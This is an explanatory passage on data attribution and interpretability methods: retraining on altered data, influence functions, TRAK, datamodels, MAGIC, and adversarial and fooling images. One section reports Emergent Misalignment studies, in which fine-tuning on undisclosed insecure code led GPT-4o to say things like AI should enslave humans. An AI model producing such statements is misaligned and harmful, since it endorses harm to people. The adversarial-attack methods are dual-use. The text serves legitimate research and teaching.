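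The two versions also differed in their training settings. Ilyas and colleagues searched for good settings for each data set, and the resulting training steps were ten times larger for the fixed labels than for the random ones. They used randomly varied copies of the photographs only in the random version. These differences in settings could explain some of the gap between 63.3% and 43.7%. They matter little for the main claim, which depends on the fixed-label network doing far better than guessing.

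The result also depends on how the pixels are changed. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the fixed-label experiment with changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained with different seeds. A new network trained on these images got only 2.8% of ordinary photographs right, compared with 33.2% using the standard method. It gave the shifted label 70.8% of the time. Some changes that fool a network are therefore specific to that network, and a new network learns nothing useful from them. Engstrom and colleagues agree and say they never meant to claim that all such changes involve useful patterns.

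Ilyas and colleagues also tried the opposite contrast, in which they removed the faint patterns. For each training photograph, they started from an unrelated one and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same late-layer activity in a robust network. The adjusted image took the label of the photograph it imitated. As a control, they did the same with an ordinary network. They then trained new networks in the usual way and measured accuracy on the original test photographs, both unaltered and with small changes designed to fool each network:

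| Training data | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered to fool the network |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Made with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Made with an ordinary network (control) | 87.7% | 0.8% |

The control shows that the new networks' gain in robustness depended on which network's activity the rebuilt images reproduced, not on the rebuilding alone. Changing only the data can therefore make a network much harder to fool, but Engstrom and colleagues add that this does not make the data the only cause. Some designs may be unable to learn the faint patterns.

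### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Researchers can also change the data used for fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards the model also produced harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code, such as statements that AI should enslave humans. It produced answers of this kind about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model did not.

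Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning doesn't show which aspect of the training changed its behavior. The cause could be more training of any kind, training on code, training on insecure code, or training on insecure code that nobody had asked for. Betley and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the same model on two control sets. One contained secure code. The other contained insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class.

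| Fine-tuning data | Is the code insecure? | Did the user ask for insecure code? | Broad misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Yes | No | About 20% |
| Secure code | No | No | Almost none |
| Insecure code for teaching | Yes | Yes | Almost none |

The results with secure code make it unlikely that fine-tuning on code is enough by itself to cause the misbehaviour. The teaching examples contain the same kind of insecure code, so their results make it unlikely that insecure code is enough either. The remaining explanation is that the insecure code is given to a user who has not asked for it. This fits Betley and colleagues' suggestion that the apparent intention behind the code matters.

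The teaching examples also change the wording of the requests, so the model might instead have learned to misbehave only when a request mentions security lessons, and the test questions didn't mention them. One way to check is to add similar wording to the test questions.

Another kind of control keeps the requests the same and changes only the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) collects 49 fine-tuning data sets from this line of research, 41 of which earlier studies had reported to cause broad misbehaviour. Its main experiments use 13 of these, and 12 have a control set with the same requests but harmless answers. Such a control rules out an effect of the requests alone, while the teaching examples test whether the same answers have a different effect when the user wants them. The study uses only data sets with at least 4,000 examples, so that a weak effect is less likely to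 come from too little training.

Later attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), who found misbehaviour that was consistent across seeds in only two of 12 models with publicly available weights, mostly at the largest sizes. It also cites Dickson (2025), who found rates well under 1% in such models, though this was about ten times the rate before fine-tuning. An effect this small can be real, but the 20% rate for GPT-4o is a poor guide to how often another model will misbehave after the same fine-tuning.

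The control sets can cause some misbehaviour too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* warns that researchers should not treat a control's rate as a fixed minimum. If 5% of answers are misaligned after training on insecure code and 2% after training on the teaching examples, the changed requests account for 3 of the 5 points, and calling the control "clean" would hide the other 2.

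According to the same paper, Tice and colleagues (2026) also varied the data used in a model's original training. They compared four versions of the data, and models trained on each version showed the effect after fine-tuning, including those that had misbehaved least beforehand.

### What the retrained networks can tell us

All these experiments measure the effect of data on a training procedure rather than on a particular network. We can say that networks trained on D₁ are 3 points more accurate on average than networks trained on D₂, but we cannot say that a particular network trained on D₂ would have gained 3 points if it had been trained on D₁. A network trained on D₁ with the same seed is only a stand-in for that network, like Jones for Smith in Lipton's example, because different data can change the direction of training from the first step.

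As with retrained ablation, we can only find out how the original network works by testing that network. Goyal and colleagues' retraining shows that balanced data can make a network use photographs more. But to find out whether the original network used the photograph to answer a particular question, we would have to change the photograph and run that network again.

Retraining also does not reveal a network's internal mechanism. Two networks that both classify by shape might do so with very different units and layers, and finding out requires examining them internally. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning on narrow data. Fine-tuning shifted the activity in similar directions for the training requests and for unrelated test questions, more than a comparison with random directions would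 suggest. This shared shift may be part of how narrow training affects behaviour on unrelated questions, but the similarity does not prove that the shift causes the misbehaviour. Changing the activity directly and observing how the answers change would be a stronger test.

They also found that the activity a test question produced before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the model's answers to it would be afterwards. So some of the variation between questions seems to depend on what the model had already learned. Comparing the models fine-tuned on insecure and secure code cannot reveal this, because both start from the same weights and the comparison shows only how they differ.

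## Removing individual training examples

Retraining on altered data shows what thousands of examples contributed together. To explain a single answer, we may want to know which training examples it depended on. The obvious test is to remove one example, retrain the network and see whether the answer changes.

### The leave-one-out effect

For a training example z and a query x, the leave-one-out effect is

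effect(z, x) = average over seeds s of [f(x; A(D without z, s)) − f(x; A(D, s))]

where f is the output of interest. Researchers often use the loss on the query. A positive effect then means that the network does worse on x without z, so z was helping.

Retraining once without z gives its effect on every query, but each training example needs its own retraining. Removing a single example also tends to change the model very little, so variation between seeds can hide the effect. Suppose removing an example raises the loss by 0.001, and the difference in loss between paired runs has a standard deviation of about 0.01 across seeds. Even 100 pairs would leave a standard error of 0.001, as large as the effect.

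In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect of removing individual training examples for GPT-2 small. They trained the model on 1,024 passages of text, then retrained it without each of 50 randomly chosen passages in turn. They used 50 seeds for the full set and for each removal, which took 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs. Testing all 1,024 passages would have taken 51,250 runs, and the full collection contains 232,585 passages. Researchers therefore usually estimate the effect.

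### A formula that avoids retraining

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a formula from statistics to deep learning. It estimates the leave-one-out effect from one trained network, using two quantities:

- The gradient ∇ℓ(z) here lists, for each weight, how fast the loss on z rises as that weight increases.
- The Hessian H is a square table with one row and one column per weight. Each entry tells how fast one slope of the average training loss changes as another weight increases. With a single weight, it is just the curvature of the loss.

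The derivation takes four steps:

1. Training has minimised the average loss J over n examples, so the gradient of J is zero.
2. Removing z subtracts ℓ(z)/n from J. At the old weights, the gradient is now −(1/n)·∇ℓ(z).
3. Moving the weights by a small amount Δ changes the gradient by about HΔ.
4. At the new minimum the gradient is zero again, so HΔ = (1/n)·∇ℓ(z).

Solving for Δ gives

Δ ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

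and the output for the query changes by about ∇f(x) · Δ. Researchers call this estimate, with or without the factor 1/n, the influence of z on x.

We can check the formula on a model with a single weight θ, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the loss on each number x is ½(θ − x)², the best θ is the average, 4. The gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing 10 changes θ by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. Refitting without 10 gives 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3.

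The error arises because removing 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, while the formula keeps using the old curvature. It does much better if we only reduce how much the number 10 counts:

| Weight given to 10 | True best θ | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| 0.5 | 3.14 | 3.25 |
| 0 (removed) | 2.00 | 2.50 |

Dividing the predicted change by the share of curvature that remains gives −1.5/0.75 = −2, the exact change here. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) study TRAK, a popular method whose full formula includes this correction. TRAK's inventors left it out in practice because it made little difference. In a similar average of 1,000 numbers, the uncorrected formula would be off by only 0.1%.

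### Where the derivation fails for deep networks

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, but as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence*, researchers rarely train networks that far. It also assumes that the Hessian has an inverse. If a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, increasing the first weight and decreasing the second by the same factor doesn't change the output. The loss is therefore flat along that path, and the Hessian at a minimum has no inverse. Even if both assumptions held, a network retrained from scratch could end up at a different minimum, far from the one the formula describes.

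The size of the Hessian is a separate problem. GPT-2 small has 124 million weights, so its Hessian has about 15 million billion entries. Practical methods compress the gradients, treat each layer separately, or do both.

When the Hessian has no inverse, the usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number λ to each entry on its diagonal. This is equivalent to penalising the weights for moving away from their current values, as Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. In the example with four numbers, damping of 0.5 reduces the predicted change from −1.5 to −1, so the formula gives θ = 3. If we actually remove 10 and add the penalty ½ · 0.5 · (θ − 4)², the best θ is 2.8. The damped formula's answer is closer to 2.8 than to the true average of 2.

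Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, reported that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) replied in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* that much of the mismatch came from comparing the estimates with the wrong quantity. They argued that the estimates approximate what happens if we start from the trained network, reduce the weight on training example z, and penalise changes to the network's weights and outputs. The estimates matched this quantity much better than they matched the results of retraining from scratch. This gives the estimates a clear meaning, but they still don't tell us how a network trained without z would behave.

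Kreer and colleagues avoid the inverse by sampling many sets of weights near the trained ones and recording the losses on z and on the query. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, learning z should help with the query. For the average of four numbers, the corresponding calculation predicts the same change of −1.5 as the ordinary formula. But it is hard to sample the neighbourhood of a deep network's weights evenly, and the researcher has to choose how large that neighbourhood is.

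### Which question a score answers

Two methods can rank training examples differently even if neither makes a calculation error. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that every score depends on three choices:

| Method | Output | Change to z | Response of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Loss on the query | Give it extra weight | One training step |
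| Influence function | Loss on the query | Give it very slightly more weight | Move to the nearby minimum |
| Leave-one-out | Any chosen output | Remove it | Train again |

One study tested how much these choices matter with a classifier with no hidden layers, trained on small pictures of clothing. The classifier's loss has a single minimum, so the effects could be calculated almost exactly. Any large disagreement therefore had to come from the choices.

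Ranking examples by their effect on the query's logit produced a very different order than ranking them by their effect on the loss. As with occlusion maps, raising every logit by the same amount changes the query's logit but not the loss. The ranking after one training step was also nearly unrelated to the ranking based on the inverse Hessian, so in this case gradient similarity, which takes less compute, was not a good approximation of the influence function.

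With all three choices fixed, the remaining error grew with the size of the change, as it does for the average of four numbers. Such a clean separation isn't possible for deep networks, because nobody can compute the exact answers. But the result means that a disagreement between two methods is not by itself evidence that one of them is inaccurate.

The choice of loss can matter a great deal in a language model. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as the value returned by a made-up function, so that only the fine-tuning documents could have taught the model these facts. They then checked whether various methods ranked those documents highest.

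The standard loss for a token with probability p is −ln p. Its gradient equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −ln[p/(1 − p)], so it is only one hundredth as large when the model gives the token a probability of 0.99. The tokens that state a well-learned fact may therefore contribute little to the document's score, while unpredictable but irrelevant words dominate it.

In one data set of invented facts, gradient similarity placed only 1% of the right documents at the top. Switching to log-odds raised this to 35%, counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%. The invented facts are an easy case, because each document contains a few distinctive words. On another benchmark, which tested methods by retraining the model without the documents they selected, log-odds improved every method, by a factor of up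 to 4.9.

### Learning from random subsets

We can also estimate the effect of single examples without removing them one by one. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) introduced datamodels, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as follows. Researchers train many networks on random subsets of the data and record each network's output for the query. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the output from the examples in the subset:

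output for subset S ≈ b + τ(1)·m(1) + τ(2)·m(2) + … + τ(n)·m(n)

where m(i) is 1 if example i is in S and 0 otherwise. The coefficient τ(i) estimates how much example i adds to the output, averaged over different selections of the other examples. LIME does the same with the visible segments of an image, but here every row of the regression requires training a network.

TRAK, the method that Tong and colleagues study, needs far fewer networks. Park and colleagues (2023) designed it to treat a trained network as approximately linear in its weights, compress the gradients with random projections, and average the scores over a few networks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, TRAK's scores are about as good as those from datamodels and take much less computation.

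Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used random subsets to find memorised examples. They define the memorisation of example z as

mem(z) = P(network labels z correctly, z in the training data) − P(network labels z correctly, z left out)

A training example's memorisation is its leave-one-out effect measured on the example itself. If networks label a photograph correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time after training without it, its memorisation is 0.75. A typical photograph of a cat would score near zero, since networks can learn its label from the other cat photographs.

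The same set of networks can be used to estimate this for every example. If 1,000 networks each train on a random 70% of the data, about 700 will have trained on any given photograph and about 300 will not. Feldman and Zhang found that memorised examples were often unusual and that some of them helped the network with similar rare cases in the test data. So a highly memorised example is not necessarily mislabelled or useless.

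### The linear datamodelling score

Random subsets also provide a way to compare scoring methods. To compute the linear datamodelling score, researchers

1. draw random subsets of the training data,
2. train networks on each subset and record the output for a query,
3. predict the output for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it, and
4. calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and recorded outputs.

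Suppose a method gives four examples the scores 3, 1, −1 and 0, and we train on subsets of two:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Recorded output |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 4 | 0.9 |
| First and third | 2 | 0.6 |
| Second and fourth | 1 | 0.7 |
| Third and fourth | −1 | 0.2 |

The method ranks the two middle subsets in the wrong order, so it scores 0.8. A perfect ranking would score 1, and random rankings would average 0.

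Li, Le and colleagues used this test on GPT-2 small with 100 subsets, each containing half of the 232,585 passages. They trained five models per subset and averaged the outputs to reduce the effect of the seed. The times are for scoring all the passages against 487 queries:

| Method | Linear datamodelling score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 0.34 | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 211 seconds |
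| Gradient similarity | 0.06 | 210 seconds |
| Similarity of internal activity | 0.01 | 0.15 seconds |

EK-FAC approximates each layer's Hessian with smaller matrices and recalculates the training gradients for every batch of queries. LoGRA compresses the gradients and stores them. LoRIF, which Li, Le and colleagues propose, stores them in a more compact form, so it can compress them less beforehand. Ignoring the Hessian, as gradient similarity does, made the predictions much worse. Looking for passages that produced similar activity in the model barely helped to identify what it had learned from.

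### How well the scores predict single removals

The 2,550 training runs provide a more direct test. Within each seed, Li, Le and colleagues gave all the models the same starting weights and the same order of examples. When they removed a passage, they left its place empty so that the other examples kept their positions. They averaged the measured effects and the predicted scores over the 50 seeds, then calculated the rank correlation between the two across the 50 removed passages for each query.

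The average correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% confidence interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA (0.353 to 0.377). The scores therefore help predict what would happen without a passage, but they rank the passages only roughly. Random variation in the measured effects, which even perfect scores could not predict, probably lowered the correlations somewhat. But averaging the scores over 50 trained models probably raised them, and someone explaining the answer of one particular model does not have 50 versions of that model.

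The confidence intervals reflect only the choice of queries. All the results rest on the same 50 passages from a training set of 1,024, so they may not hold for a large model trained on millions of documents. Li, Le and colleagues also applied LoRIF to a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, where repeated retraining was not feasible. They checked the scores by training the model for one extra step on the highest-ranked examples and measuring how much more probable its answer became. This does not show whether the model would have answered differently without those examples.

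A rough ranking may be enough to find the few examples with the largest effects. Tong and colleagues prove that TRAK's linear approximation and random projections can cause large errors and change the exact ranking. They also prove that examples with much larger effects than the others still get much larger scores. Their main proofs assume that the model has fewer weights than training examples, which is often false for deep networks.

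### Following the whole training run

A method called MAGIC traces the gradient of the query's loss back through every training step, which gives the exact effect of a very small change in an example's weight. It does not need the assumption that training ended at a minimum. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on small language models that learned arithmetic from a mixture of web text and synthetic problems.

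Over a complete run of 30,518 steps, the numbers in the calculation grew so large that 45% of the scores were no longer finite. Lee and colleagues made all the scores finite by limiting the size of the gradients during the calculation, but the resulting linear datamodelling scores, 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds with 12 subsets each, were not distinguishable from zero.

The method worked much better over short stretches of training. In a model with 152 million weights, Lee and colleagues scored the data for 100 steps at four different stages, then removed random sets of 1% of the data and retrained from the same checkpoint. The typical score for predicting the effect of removal was above 0.99 at three stages and at least 0.86 at the other. These scores are not comparable with LoRIF's 0.34, because it is much easier to predict the effect of removing 1% of the data from 100 steps than that of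 removing half the data from an entire run.

The training settings also mattered. For a smaller model, windows with large batches scored between 0.90 and 0.99, but one with 400 steps scored −0.08 and one with small batches scored 0.08. Lee and colleagues had fixed the total amount of data, so smaller batches also meant more steps, and they could not tell which of the two was responsible. So a method that passes the test with some training settings may fail with others.

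Even the accurate scores applied only to a single run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text under a different seed, batch size or optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the rankings barely correlated (−0.01 to 0.09), so the blocks that mattered in one run were mostly not the ones that mattered in another. Such scores can help explain how one model's training went, but they don't show which examples a model generally needs to learn the skill.

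### Do the top-ranked examples contain what the model learned?

People who look at the top-ranked examples usually hope to find the source of an answer. To test whether this works, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on all the training data and another on the same data without any of the sentences that had a certain property. They then selected test questions that only the first model got right, since its success on these probably depended on the removed sentences.

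For each question, they compared a correct sentence with an incorrect one that differed only in the property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked training sentences by the difference

influence on the correct sentence − influence on the incorrect sentence

which is a contrastive score in Lipton's sense, with the incorrect sentence as the foil. The results for the largest set of grammar experiments and for facts about the world were:

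| Property | Best share of top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" ("There are few cars") | 86% |
| Words that need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore"), and word order in certain questions | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns ("himself", "herself") | 30% |
| Facts, from a general collection of texts | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% |

For reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative, ranking had to use the foil as well as the correct sentence. A simple search for matching words reached 100% on reflexive pronouns, better than every influence method, and did about as well as the best of them on the questions. It did worse on the other properties.

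A sentence without the property may still belong at the top of the ranking. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 19% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both of the things the fact connects, and 66% mentioned only one, such as Paris but not France. Some of that 66% may have made "Paris" a more likely answer in general without teaching the model anything about France.

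The test for facts is also weaker than the test for grammar, because removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points. Either the filter missed some sentences or the models could guess many facts from other evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single seed for each comparison, so some of the selected questions may have changed from wrong to right by chance.

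### Duplicates and groups

Leave-one-out effects can miss what a network learned from, even when they are measured perfectly. Suppose a network answers a question correctly whenever its training data contain at least one copy of a document. If the data contain two or more copies, removing any one of them leaves the answer correct, so every copy has an effect of zero. The same thing happens when we cover one of two image regions that show the same evidence.

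Random subsets can reveal duplicates, but the result depends on the size of the subsets. If each document enters a subset with probability q, a copy makes a difference only when all the other copies are missing, which happens with probability (1 − q)^(k − 1):

| Copies | Leave-one-out effect | Datamodel, half of the data | Datamodel, a tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
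| 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.39 |

Small subsets make it easier to detect duplicates, but networks trained on a tenth of the data may work quite differently from the one we want to explain. Duplicates also lower memorisation estimates. If the photograph with a memorisation of 0.75 appears twice in the data, and either copy is enough for the network to learn it, the estimate from subsets containing 70% of the data falls to about 0.23, even though the network has memorised the photograph just as well as before.

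Documents that state the same fact in different words can also act as copies. In an experiment with made-up functions, Yu and colleagues increased the number of differently worded documents per fact from 1 to 50. The share of the right documents that TRAK placed at the top fell from about 90% to below 10%, and EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. When 50 documents state the same fact, removing one may have so little effect that it is hard to distinguish from removing an unrelated document. A method that does poorly on this test may therefore still estimate single removals well, but we can't rely on its rankings to find all the sources of a well-documented fact.

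The opposite problem arises when a network's behavior depends on two documents both being in the training data. Adding up the effects of removing each one separately then counts the same effect twice, as with the AND network. To measure what several examples contribute together, researchers have to remove them as a group.

Li, Le and colleagues removed the passages that LoRIF ranked highest for each of ten queries and retrained GPT-2 small on the rest. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower when the model predicts the text better:

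| Passages removed | Change after removing the highest-ranked | Change after removing the lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Removing data also shortened training, which could have raised perplexity by itself. But this applies to both columns, and perplexity rose in one and fell in the other, so the ranking clearly separated helpful passages from unhelpful ones. Scores that only roughly predict the effect of removing a single example can still be useful for choosing large groups of examples.

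Groups can also be based on what the examples have in common. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the synthetic data consisted of four types of text. They removed an equal amount of each type in turn, continued training from the point where the skill was starting to appear, and tested the models on 200 new problems:

| Removed text | Problems solved (average of three seeds) |
|---|---|
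| Random selection | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Explanations in words | 144 |

Roughly the same types had the strongest effects across seeds and training settings, although the rankings of individual blocks varied. Worked examples were clearly necessary for passing this test, but they were also the only type written in the same format as the test problems. The model may have needed them to learn how to combine two operations, how to write down its answer, or both. Distinguishing these explanations would take another controlled comparison, such as one with worked examples in a different format.

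## Inputs that fool a network

A researcher looking for a counterexample starts from a claim about a network and searches for an input that contradicts it.

### What one image can refute

A single image can refute the general claim that a network recognises buses by their shape, though no number of correctly labelled ordinary photographs could prove it. If the network confidently labels a flat pattern of yellow and black stripes "bus", the shape of a bus is not necessary for the label. If it stops labelling a photograph "bus" after a change that leaves the bus's outline intact, the shape is not sufficient.

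A counterexample doesn't show how often the claim fails, though. The researcher may have searched millions of candidates to find it, so it is not a fair sample of the images the network normally receives. The weaker claim that the network usually relies on shape could still be true. Testing it requires counting how often it holds across many images, as Geirhos and colleagues did with images such as cats with elephant skin.

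The counterexample also doesn't show what the network uses instead of shape. The network could be responding to yellow and black stripes, stripes of any colour, or some unnamed texture. Finding out which takes more comparisons.

### Images that look unchanged

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image with a change too small to notice that makes a network give the wrong answer. For a photograph x and a wrong class l, they looked for the smallest change r that satisfies

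f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

where f here returns the predicted class. Finding the smallest change exactly is too hard, so they minimised

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

and adjusted c, the price of changing the image, until the network gave the class they wanted.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that, for every image and network tested, a small change to the image made the network misclassify it. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled all the altered photographs "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

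Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than changes designed to fool it. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with designed changes of about 0.06. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still labeled about half of them correctly.

As a contrast, the two photographs are almost ideal. They differ only by r, so r explains why the network answered "ostrich" rather than the correct class. But r looks like faint static, so the explanation is true and tells a person next to nothing. (Edits that people can interpret are the subject of the next section.)

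### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like a weighted sum. Take a score that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If we shift every input by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, every shift pushes the score the same way. With m for the average size of a weight, the score rises by

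ε · m · n

For 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and shifts of 0.1:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Shift one input by 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Shift all 1,000 by 0.1, up or down at random | Typically about 0.03 either way |
| Shift all 1,000 by 0.1, each in the direction of its weight | 1 |

No single input changes much, but if the score is the difference between two classes' logits, adding 1 to it multiplies the odds of the first class over the second by about 2.7. Random shifts mostly cancel out, so noise is much less effective. The effect grows with the number of inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so with weights of the same size, shifting each input by 0.0007 would be enough.

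A deep network may behave like a weighted sum when its input changes only slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore took the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and shifted every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raised the loss. This takes one backward pass instead of a long search. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 left handwritten digits readable to people but made one network misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

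Adversarial training, which uses both such images and ordinary ones, cut this error to 17.9% in a larger version of the network. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 90%. Both results fit the linear account.

Different networks often give an altered image the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this happens because the networks all resemble the simple linear classifier one could train on the same data. When their deep network and such a classifier both mislabeled an altered digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and a much less linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that this resemblance doesn't explain all the shared mistakes.

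*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the assumption that networks respond linearly to such alterations. It followed networks' outputs along a straight line from an image to its altered version. If the linear account were exactly right, both images would lie in the same linear region. Instead, the line crossed from one region to another, and the output bent more often along it than in random directions. The response is therefore not strictly linear, but the output could still rise steadily enough across the bends for small changes to add up.

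A bigger gap is that the formula would give the same result whether the weights respond to a real difference between pandas and gibbons or to an accident of training.

### Patterns with a confident label

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from random images instead of photographs. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce what they called fooling images:

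1. Generate random images, run the network on them, and keep the highest-scoring image for each class.
2. Pick one of these images at random and alter it slightly.
3. Run the network on the result. If it beats the current best image for any class, it takes that image's place.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for hundreds or thousands of generations.

In one version, the algorithm altered pixels independently, which produced images like television static. In the other, it altered a small program that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns with symmetry and repetition. The table gives the median confidence for images evolved on a digit-reading network and on AlexNet:

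| Network | Type of image | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Static | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | Regular patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Regular patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs it labelled correctly was 86.7%. Images of static rarely fooled AlexNet, but the network still assigned some to 45 of the 1,000 classes with at least 99% confidence.

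Many of the patterns contain something typical of their class. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Some patterns repeat one element many times, and removing the extra copies often lowered the network's confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the network tends to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects, since few real objects have dozens of copies of the same part. The removal test is stronger evidence than the images alone, because it shows the effect of changing one thing.

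Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the structure in the evolved images comes from the way the search algorithm draws them, and that a network can be fooled without it. When they gave a digit-reading network random noise, it assigned more than 50% probability to some digit in 98% of cases. Part of the problem is that softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, so these classifiers have no output for "none of these".

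### Retraining on the fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make digit networks harder to fool by adding a class for fooling images and retraining. They did this repeatedly, evolving new images against each retrained network and adding them to the extra class. That class made up about a quarter of the 15th network's training data, but new images still reached a median confidence of 99.15%.

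Retraining worked much better for AlexNet. Adding 9,000 fooling images to its training data cut its median confidence in newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, which people had bred on a website using the same kind of program, into the new class for fooling images. It had learned to detect the program's style, so the drop in confidence is weak evidence of how it would handle meaningless images from another source.

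### Can people guess the label?

Nguyen and colleagues called their images unrecognisable based on their own judgement. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested that judgement by showing people 48 of the regular patterns and asking them to guess the network's label. People chose the network's label over a random one from the set 74% of the time. About 90% of participants did better than chance when choosing from all 48 labels.

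Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. With 48 labels, a participant who matched the network on just two of the 48 images counted as doing better than chance. By the same method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would seem to agree with the network. Average agreement is more informative, and it depends heavily on which labels people can choose from:

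| Choice of labels | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| All 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Four labels, three of them random (ten images) | 50% | 25% |
| Four labels that all suit the image (ten images) | 28.5% | 25% |

The last two rows come from a new experiment by Dujmović and colleagues. The network labelled an image of a fluorescent orange curve "volcano". Most random alternatives have nothing orange and curved about them, so people can rule them out. The colour and the curve no longer helped when the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People could see why the network might choose "volcano" over "bagel", but not over "table lamp".

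In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made new static images that two ImageNet networks classified with confidence. People matched these images to their classes no better than chance overall, and they did not reliably beat chance on any single image. So some fooling images contain hints that people can use, but people found none in these.

### Quirks or real patterns?

These images may fool a network because of arbitrary quirks in its particular weights, or because they contain patterns that help distinguish the classes but that people don't use. The retraining experiments by Ilyas and colleagues support the second explanation for many adversarial examples, while Nakkiran's show that others are specific to one network.

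Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, give every altered image a score that places it between these two extremes. They train four more copies of the network with different seeds, average their outputs, and compute

score = (difference between the outputs for the original and altered images) / (average difference for two ordinary images from the two classes)

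If the score is near 0, the copies hardly respond to the change, so the attack exploits a quirk of the network it targets. If the score is near 1, the copies respond as if the object had changed. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the weakest successful attacks exploited quirks, while most of the stronger ones changed patterns that the copies also used.

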